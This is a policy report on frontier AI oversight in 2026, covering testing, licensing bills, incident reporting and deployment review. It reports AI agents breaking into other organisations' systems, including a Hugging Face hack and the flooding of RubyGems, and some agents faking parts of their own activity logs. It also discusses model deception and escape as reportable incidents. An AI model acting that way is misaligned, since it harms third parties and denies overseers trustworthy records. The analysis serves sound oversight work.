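Testing in the broad sense did set off the restrictions, since Amazon's researchers were red-teaming the model. But Amazon was a customer and investor, and its findings reached the government through a chief executive's phone call. The people who decided on the restrictions were not testers either. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* notes that Bessent has no direct responsibility for AI testing. It also describes CAISI's director, Chris Fall, holding technical meetings in Washington after Lutnick had signed the letter.

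The NSA's role is less clear. It may have run classified tests of Mythos or Fable that persuaded it to push for export controls, but the public accounts link its concern to the growing list of organisations with access to Mythos rather than to test results.

GPT-5.6 is the model most likely to have been restricted because of a government examination, since officials saw its abilities before they asked for a limited release. It is unclear whether they ran their own tests or watched a demonstration by OpenAI. They were also still designing the framework for testing such models when they made the request. They seem to have restricted the model partly to gain time to examine it.

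Testing probably mattered more to how the restrictions ended than to how they began. Once officials had blocked Fable, they needed a reason to allow it again, and a technical review of the model and its safeguards could provide one. The tests Anthropic had volunteered for in May and early June did not protect it when officials changed their minds. A company in that position could reasonably ask what it gains from cooperating before launch, other than the test findings.

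### The unpublished framework

The White House finished its voluntary framework by 3 August, about two months after the order. A few days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official who confirmed the framework was complete did not explain how officials would measure hacking ability or report the results. Officials invited companies to the White House to discuss the framework, and Altman had visited the week before. The public had still not seen the framework by 10 September.

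The test questions should stay secret because developers could train their models on them, and some questions might teach attackers useful methods. But the White House could publish the review procedure without revealing the questions, including how long a review takes, who decides, what happens after a bad result and how a company can challenge the decision. These points had caused the trouble in June.

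The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. This is a serious gap in the testing of American developers' models, because a test before release is the last chance to keep a dangerous open-weight model from the public. Including these models would have solved only part of the problem, since many of the best come from Chinese companies that have little reason to volunteer them to the NSA. American testers can still examine the Chinese models after release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

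### CAISSI and its independence

On 29 September Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that technology executives signed a separate accord at the same time. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not said how it will check whether they keep their promises.

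CAISI became CAISSI, but the NIST page gives it almost the same work as Lutnick's instructions of June 2025 did.

The centre's leadership changed more than its mission. Fall resigned in July after three months as director, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over while keeping his own job (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The centre still had no permanent director in November. Meanwhile, other officials were gaining influence over AI policy. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with Bessent and Vice President JD Vance among its members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

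On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to answer informally to one of its offices. The story, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

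A commerce secretary could rewrite CAISI's instructions without asking Congress, so it was never independent in the way a court is. But its published reports let outsiders compare its findings with what companies and politicians said. Without most of those reports, outsiders would have no easy way to notice if someone at the White House changed a result. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

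In June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Like the failed bills of 2024, the bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would do less to protect the centre's findings unless it also required the centre to publish them.

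## What would licensing require, and why has it not been adopted?

In June 2026, President Trump rejected a mandatory licence for frontier models, which the head of OpenAI had proposed to Congress three years earlier. Proposals since then have differed in what they mean by a licence. A government could license the company that builds a model, the model's training, or its release.

### Three things a government could license

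No British or American law creates any of these licences for frontier AI, so the table describes how they would typically work.

| | Developer | Training run | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | A company that wants to build models above a set size or ability | The company, before each large run | The company, once the model is finished |
| What it must show | Secure computers, competent staff and a working system for managing risk | Protection against theft and an assessment of the planned model's risks | Test results for this model and evidence that its safeguards work |
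| After a refusal | The company cannot do frontier work | The run does not start, but older models stay on sale | The model stays inside the company |
| After a breach | The company can lose the right to build any frontier model | Officials can stop the run | Officials can order the model off the market |

Licensing companies, training runs or releases would each leave a gap. A company can be run well enough to get a licence and still train a dangerous model. Officials deciding whether to allow a training run can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so they have to judge from its planned size and from earlier models. By the time a model needs a release licence, employees may have been using it for months.

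*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) says that release licences are the closest match to those in other high-risk industries, but may be inadequate for models that could cause large-scale harm, because someone could steal or leak a model before its release. A development licence could require a company to protect its models, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run.

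### How the proposal began

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as self-replication. Testing was therefore part of this licensing proposal, and the agency would use the results to decide on licences.

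The other two witnesses disagreed about how far to go. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wanted a safety review before wide release, much like the FDA's. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology.

In a paper published that July, Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, were more cautious about licensing than Altman. They wanted governments to develop safety standards and make companies register and report their work. They wrote that licensing "may become warranted" if models began to pose severe enough risks to public safety.

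The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, went further in September 2023. Under their framework, an independent body would license companies that built advanced general-purpose models, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. The licence would apply mainly to the developer, which would have to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents to keep it. The two senators never turned this outline into a licensing law.

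Their next proposal, which they introduced that September, did not require a licence. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would make the Energy Department set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part before deploying models above a computing threshold, and hand over code, weights and training data on request. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the fine for refusing would be at least $1 million a day.

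The bill takes the intermediate option of making testing compulsory without setting a pass mark. A company that cooperated fully and got alarming results would apparently still have met its requirements. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill gives the department no power to regulate developers, but calls it "a de facto regulatory scheme" because of the penalties. The department would also have to send Congress annual recommendations for federal oversight, so licensing could have come later.

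Altman changed his position too. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. OpenAI's June 2026 policy proposal included an evaluator that could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

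The incidents of summer 2026 revived the idea of giving the government power to block AI models. Senators from both parties discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that their draft would have let Washington block unsafe models but also override state AI laws. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

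Three stronger proposals were under consideration by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who would test | Power over release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Energy Department | No deployment unless the developer takes part | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |
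| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organisations | Government could block a model | Revised bill, not passed |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | No release without approval | Newly introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary could block a model | Discussion draft |

Only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing system. Under the FRONTIER and SAFE proposals, officials would apparently have to step in to stop a release. The difference would matter most if the regulator were short of staff, because a backlog would delay companies under a licensing system but let models through if officials had to act to block them.

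Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act would set binding safety standards. It would also let the Commerce Department's testing centre limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but note that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately.

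A separate bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It hasn't passed either, and any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

Democrats will then control both chambers. Maria Cantwell, who may chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed federal safety standards with continuous testing by the government and outside groups. An aide said enforcement was still undecided but could include civil or criminal penalties, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

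Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects Trump to veto any such law, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. The administration does put some pressure on companies, though. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

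### Europe's duties without a licence

The European Union's AI Act takes a middle course. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will.

The company must then evaluate the model, including by red-teaming, and assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. It does not need the Commission's permission to release the model.

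The Commission can demand documents and information from a company. If these are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if there are signs of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can then tell the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

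The companies' duties under the Act took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later. Companies with models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too little time to judge how firmly it will use them.

The Commission has a large advantage over UK AISI because a company selling in the EU can't lawfully refuse it access. Compared with a licensing authority, though, it may act too late, for example after people have downloaded a model's weights.

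American states have passed lighter rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting in California, New York and Illinois.

### Amodei's plan of November 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic asked in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for a government power to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, extended this proposal to training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for a law on frontier AI.

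Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organisations licensed by the government, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Stanton quotes Amodei as wanting a "well-defined administrative process" for such decisions, which Anthropic did not get in June.

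Amodei's plan comes close to licensing both training and release, although the only licences in it are for the testers. It would require companies to submit to tests, but it leaves open whether they would have to wait for approval or could go ahead unless officials objected.

The plan would also place outside evaluators inside companies, with roughly the access an employee has, and limit how fast AI abilities advance across the industry. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. The company has also delayed training its next model from November to January. The 14-day wait fits Amodei's argument that a law has to bind everyone, since a company that waited 90 days alone could fall behind, but it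 also shows that companies may be willing to give up little without a law.

He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. OpenAI's leaders have since said that companies should prove their safety measures before building more capable systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). That is closer to Altman's 2023 position than to his 2025 position.

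### Which objections explain the choice of testing?

The best argument against licensing in 2023 was that there was no agreed standard for a safe model. A licensing official has to approve or reject a model, while UK AISI can report an uncertain result and leave the decision to the company. British ministers also said they couldn't regulate AI well until they understood it better, so this objection probably explains much of their decision not to adopt licensing.

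Some licensing is possible without a standard for certifying models as safe. Officials could, for example, require good security for model weights. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests starting with broad principles, supervising closely how companies apply them, and writing more detailed rules as regulators learn. The US government also restricted Fable 5 in June 2026 without such a standard.

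Delay is a more serious problem for licensing than for voluntary testing. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between July and November 2026, so reviews as long as the FDA's would have left officials judging models that OpenAI had already replaced. A law could set a deadline for licensing decisions, but UK AISI's most thorough tests also take several weeks. Voluntary testing avoids the delay mostly because the company can launch before the testers finish. Completing the tests before release would cause some of the same delay, even without licensing.

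David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape regulation for their own benefit. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raises the suspicion that large companies want rules that keep out new competitors. This is a reasonable worry about any expensive licence.

The usual response to the concern that licensing would burden new companies is to exempt small ones. Anthropic's June proposal would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and are large businesses, for example with over $500 million in AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That would protect a start-up at first, but the company would face the costs just as it began to compete with Anthropic. Support for binding rules also extends well beyond the large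 AI companies. In September, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked the Senate for mandatory government standards in a letter published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group. Voluntary testing largely avoids burdening new companies because they can decline it, which may have made it more attractive to officials who wanted to encourage competition.

Open-weight models are difficult for both licensing and testing because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. A licence could prevent a domestic company from publishing them, though it would also restrict open research. Neither approach can do much about weights published abroad. Open-weight models therefore give governments little reason to prefer testing to licensing, except that testing lets them avoid deciding whether to ban publication.

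Foreign competition seems to have mattered more in Washington. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation", as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and said that China would do nothing to hold back its own AI. To address the concern about competition, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with tighter controls on chip sales to China, blocks on its use of foreign data centres and better protection against theft. This might preserve the American lead, but only if the controls are enforced. The objection applies much less to voluntary testing because it doesn't hold a model back.

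Opponents of licensing in Congress also had an easier task than its supporters, because most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate and can fail even with majority support. The voluntary testing programme needed no such vote and could continue while Congress debated alternatives.

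## What would monitoring and incident reporting after release add?

Officials who test or license a model before release have little evidence from its use. The evidence improves quickly after release, because failures too rare to show up in a short test begin to appear once millions of people use the model. Someone still has to notice those failures, recognise that they are related and tell a person who can act.

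Post-market surveillance looks for patterns across many uses, including harms that seem unremarkable individually. Under an incident regime, a company reports a single failure and, ideally, someone investigates it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argued that governments need reports of harm after release because even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious failure.

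### The data that monitoring would need

Companies hold most of the information a regulator would need to monitor a frontier model.

| Data | Who holds it | What it could reveal | Obstacle to sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | The developer, and any organisation that has built the model into its own systems | How many people rely on the model for medical advice, for example | Conversations contain private information |
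| Complaints | Developers, hospitals, banks, regulators and courts | A harm that each of them has seen only once or twice | Confidential records and no common format |
| Misuse | The developer's security staff and the police | New ways of getting round safeguards | Details could help other attackers |
| Changes to the model | The developer | Whether a harm began after an update | Trade secrets |

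Nobody has complete usage data for a model whose weights anyone can download. Even a developer that runs the model itself may know only part of what happened. If a model used by a hospital suggests the wrong dose, the developer may have a record of the text but not know that a patient fell ill. The hospital knows about the patient but not that other hospitals have had the same problem.

Usage data can reveal things that no test before release could. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure does not show that ChatGPT harmed any of these people, but it gives a regulator good reason to ask how the model responds to them.

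A regulator can usually do this kind of monitoring without reading conversations, which limits the privacy problem. A company could report how many conversations fell into each category and let an auditor check a sample. It could also give the date and purpose of an update without revealing how it trained the model. Getting these figures regularly is harder, because nobody can make most companies produce them. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others share information about threats and vulnerabilities, and notes that OpenAI regularly reports on malicious uses it has stopped. These reports are useful, but a regulator can't calculate how common a problem is from cases that the company has selected.

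### How drug regulators look for a signal

Drug regulators have long worked with incomplete data. The FDA receives roughly two million reports a year of suspected side effects and other problems with medicines. The reports don't show how many people took each drug without trouble, so the agency can't use them alone to calculate how common a side effect is. But it can check whether one harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug.

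Suppose a regulator has 1,000 reports about a product and 10,000 about all the others.

| | Reports naming a given harm | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |
| All other products | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

In this invented example, dividing 3% by 1% gives a reporting ratio of 3. The 95% confidence interval is about 2.0 to 4.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A regulator would take such a result seriously. A common rule of thumb is to look more closely when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases and the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

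The ratio still does not prove that the product causes the harm. Suppose the product has a million users and the others combined also have a million. Then 30 of the product's users have reported the harm, compared with 100 users of the others. The product looks safer per user, and its ratio is high only because its users report so few other problems.

Publicity can also inflate the ratio. If 20 of the 30 reports arrived just after a television story about the harm, removing them leaves 10 out of 980, and the ratio falls to about 1. The ratio may also be high because the product attracts people who were already at greater risk.

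Most side effects never reach a regulator. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. The ratio can still be accurate if people leave out the same share of every kind of report, because the missing reports cancel out, but it will be skewed if a company makes one kind of complaint unusually hard to file.

Investigators can therefore use a high ratio to decide where to look. For an AI product, they could read the logs, check whether the harm became more common after an update, and compare similar people who used different products. AI companies often have a record of exactly what the model wrote, whereas a doctor may have to rely on a patient's memory. But a drug's formula can stay the same for decades. If a company updates its model every month, a regulator may never collect 1,000 reports about a single version.

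### What developers have to report

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). California passed SB 53 that September. New York's governor signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December and the final version in March 2026.

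| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| What counts | Stolen weights or loss of control that causes death or injury, catastrophic harm, and some deception of the developer by its model | Much the same as California | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment |
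| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers | Developers of models with "systemic risk" |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Who receives it | California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office |
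| What is published | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | Annual reports by the new office | No routine publication of reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the act's 72-hour reporting deadline a marked departure from California's law. A short deadline doesn't guarantee a useful report, though. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says a report must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. California's law requires the same information.

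The European code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily, goes further. It gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harms. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that companies must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

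Europe's list of harms is also much broader. If a model led to unlawful discrimination, that could be a reportable incident in Europe but would not normally meet the definition in either American state.

California's definition of a reportable incident excludes some alarming events. LawAI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* points out that if a foreign state stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would often have nothing to report until someone was hurt. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which a developer can't judge with any confidence. Catastrophic harm means at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

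The EU's definition of a serious incident is difficult to apply to general-purpose models because legislators wrote it for AI products with a particular purpose. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, explains that "property" in the definition appears to mean physical objects, which could exclude many cyberattacks. Under the European Commission's guidelines, serious cybersecurity breaches count, but the guidelines don't bind the courts. It is also unclear how far the reporting duty covers models that a company uses only internally.

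Article 73 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities. Regulators could eventually learn more about everyday harms from these reports than from the rules for frontier models. But the EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems by 16 months, according to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026).

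### What companies have reported so far

California now has a confidential portal where both developers and the public can report incidents, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Large developers also have to send Cal OES a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, so a company that assesses less has less to report.

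SB 53's first big test was the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. At a hearing on 10 August, a Cal OES official said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. California has not yet published its first annual summary, so outsiders can't tell whether companies have had no qualifying incidents or have failed to report them.

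OpenAI did notify the European AI Office about the hack. According to Herbosch, it did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public source of software, with hundreds of packages. It hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Herbosch thinks uncertainty about the law may partly explain this. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Neither American state law clearly allows an incident office to do that.

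*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that companies still decide how, when and what to report. Some companies want that to change. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its proposal covers conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would include another incident like the Hugging Face hack, but the proposal would apparently leave the high threshold for stolen weights in place.

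In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also asked for a new definition of a reportable incident that includes loss of control. LawAI suggests requiring companies to report certain events even if no one is hurt, including the theft of model weights, an autonomous cyberattack and a model's escape from its developer's controls. These events are better triggers for reporting than a judgement about catastrophic risk because a company can see whether they have happened.

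### Crash reports and accident investigations

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) took much the same approach in June 2021, when it ordered companies to report serious crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Companies had to report a crash if the system had been in use within the previous 30 seconds and, for example, an airbag had inflated or someone had gone to hospital. They did not have to determine first whether the automation was at fault. They had one day to report, which NHTSA extended to five in 2025.

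NHTSA's first results, published a year later, included 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas. The agency warned against using the counts to rank manufacturers, because they didn't reflect how far each company's cars had driven. Companies whose cars automatically send back crash data also learn about more crashes. As with drug reports, regulators could use the figures to decide what to investigate, but not to determine which product was most dangerous.

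A company can also leave the most important fact out of an incident report. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. The company later agreed to pay the agency a $1.5 million penalty and, in a separate criminal case, admitted filing a false report.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents. It is independent of the FAA and can demand records and testimony, but it can't fine a company or ground an aircraft. Federal law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so people have less reason to hide mistakes from it.

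When an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX lost a panel in 2024, a simple incident report could have recorded the loss within hours, but the NTSB took 17 months to explain it. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to allow a repair. Nobody documented this, so nobody checked that the bolts were back in place. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and also criticised the FAA's oversight. The FAA might have been less frank about its own failings if it had led the investigation.

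Nobody has comparable powers to investigate AI incidents. METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face hack because OpenAI gave them access. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited their review to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregular behaviour much earlier. The two groups also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that existing rules do not reliably ensure independent investigation or help the rest of the industry learn from an incident. For example, Cal OES can share reports with other parts of government, but not with another developer whose models may have the same fault. LawAI wants Cal OES to be able to warn other developers confidentially, compel records and testimony, bring in outside experts and publish what it finds.

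### When a report would come too late

The most serious objection to relying on monitoring and incident reporting is that the harm usually comes before the report. People accept this for many products because a few early injuries can lead to a repair or a recall. But waiting for harm would be a terrible way to discover that a model can help a novice start a pandemic. A report also can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. For harms of this kind, monitoring cannot replace tests or other controls before release.

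Incident reporting can provide some warning of a disaster if the law covers near misses. Wei and Heim define an incident to include events that could have caused harm but didn't. OpenAI had not intended to release the main model in the Hugging Face hack, so a report could have warned officials before the public had anything similar. But a disaster may happen without a near miss first, or the people who see the near miss may not understand it.

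Finding the cause of an incident can also be difficult. If a bank's model gives a customer bad advice, the fault may lie in the model, the bank's instructions or the employee who approved the answer. Logs help, and LawAI's proposal would require developers to preserve evidence for five years. But logs are not always reliable, since some of OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs. A developer also has no logs from a model that someone has downloaded and run privately. An investigator with access to both the bank and the developer would have a much better chance of finding the cause than either company alone.

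Companies may not report incidents. Pacific Gas and Electric paid a $45,273 penalty for failing to report an injury, in the first enforcement action resolved under the US Chemical Safety Board's 2020 reporting rule, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board announces ‘first-ever enforcement action’ on reporting rule*. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, but it applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is always less than 0.2% of that revenue. Europe's maximum is at least 15 times as high for such a company.

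Higher fines could help, but a company that fears them may stop looking for problems. LawAI therefore suggests requiring reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Herbosch suggests protecting companies from sanctions over incidents they report. American aviation has had similar protection since the 1970s. Pilots and others can report mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within 10 days. Such protection would be harder to justify for a company that had knowingly ignored a danger.

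Other people can report too. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, and both state laws give the public a way to report incidents. Victims of a cyberattack may also be more willing than the developer to describe it, if they can tell that an AI model was responsible.

### Why these tools received less effort

Legislators have given incident reporting a firmer legal basis than testing, which is still voluntary in Britain and the United States. Europe, California and New York have made incident reporting compulsory, and so has Illinois, according to a KPMG comparison. It is mainly the specialist AI agencies and their funders that have put less effort into incident reporting than into testing.

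The available figures support this, though they are far from complete. UK AISI and its American counterpart together have roughly $90 million a year, and both are best known for testing. Neither California nor the Commission seems to have published a budget for AI incident reporting alone. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, but even that figure counts people who evaluate models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October critics were complaining about the pace and resources of enforcement. New York plans to fund its office with fees from developers, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, but the office has not opened yet.

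Investigating incidents properly is expensive. The NTSB has roughly 400 staff and a budget of about $140 million, although it covers railways, ships, roads and pipelines as well as aircraft. An agency investigating AI incidents would have far fewer cases, but it would need staff who understand frontier models and companies' internal systems.

Timing also favored testing, because few serious incidents involving frontier models were known when Britain and the United States set up their institutes in 2023. Testers could produce results immediately, while UK AISI's early idea of a public channel for reporting harm would have taken longer to show its value. Monitoring also requires companies to supply data continually, which is much more to ask of them than lending a model for a few weeks.

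Federal politics made compulsory reporting harder. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has opposed state rules for frontier AI because it fears overregulation. New York's office may accept federal rules in place of its own reporting requirements, according to Davis Polk, but Congress has not passed any.

A lack of legal power does not fully explain the gaps in AI incident reporting. NHTSA used its existing powers to order crash reports in 2021. When the Biden administration required AI developers to report to the government in 2023, it could probably have asked about serious incidents, but the order's reporting rule for frontier models did not include them.

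## What would reviewing each use of a model add?

Deployment-context review examines a single hospital, bank or office before it starts using a model. The reviewer asks whether the model, with the tools and staff it will have there, is safe enough for the job. An incident report usually concerns a single site too, but it is written after something has gone wrong.

### How a review would work

Suppose a government agency that pays disability benefits wants a model to read claims and draft decisions. The agency would describe the whole arrangement, and a reviewer would compare the description with what happens in the office.

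| Question | The agency's answer | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| What is the task? | Drafting decisions on new claims | Managers also plan to use it to reassess old ones |
| Whom does it affect? | Claimants and their families | One claimant in 10 needs an interpreter |
| What can the model reach and do? | Read medical files | It can also stop payments |
| Who checks its work? | A caseworker approves every draft | Caseworkers have three minutes per case |
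| How can it fail? | It may misread a medical report | It treats a missing report as a sign of good health |
| How can people appeal? | In writing, within a month | Payments stop during the appeal |

The reviewer would then test everything together. Caseworkers would process old claims with known correct answers at their normal speed, and the reviewer would count the wrong decisions they missed. Some test claims should be deliberately difficult, with contradictory documents or hidden instructions for the model to approve the claim.

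After that, the reviewer could approve the arrangement, refuse it or ask for changes, such as removing the model's ability to stop payments. The agency would need another review if the developer updated the model or managers gave it a new tool. Cutting the checking time from three minutes to one should also count as a major change, even though the model would be the same.

### One model in two offices

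Suppose two benefits offices use the same model, each on 10,000 cases a month, and it makes an error in 2% of cases, or 200 per office. Caseworkers in the first office catch 90% of the errors, so 20 wrong decisions reach claimants. Caseworkers in the second catch 20%, so 160 wrong decisions reach claimants. Testing the model alone would produce the same result for both offices, even though the second lets through eight times as many errors.

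Even if the developer halved the model's error rate, the second office would let through 80 errors a month, four times as many as the first office did with the old model.

The number of errors also doesn't measure how bad they are. If an error in the first office delays a payment by a week, and one in the second leaves somebody without an income for three months, the difference in harm is much more than eightfold.

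The average error rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 claimants need an interpreter, and half of the model's 200 errors affect them. The model's error rate is then 10% for those claimants and about 1.1% for everyone else. A reviewer who knows who the claimants are can check for this kind of difference.

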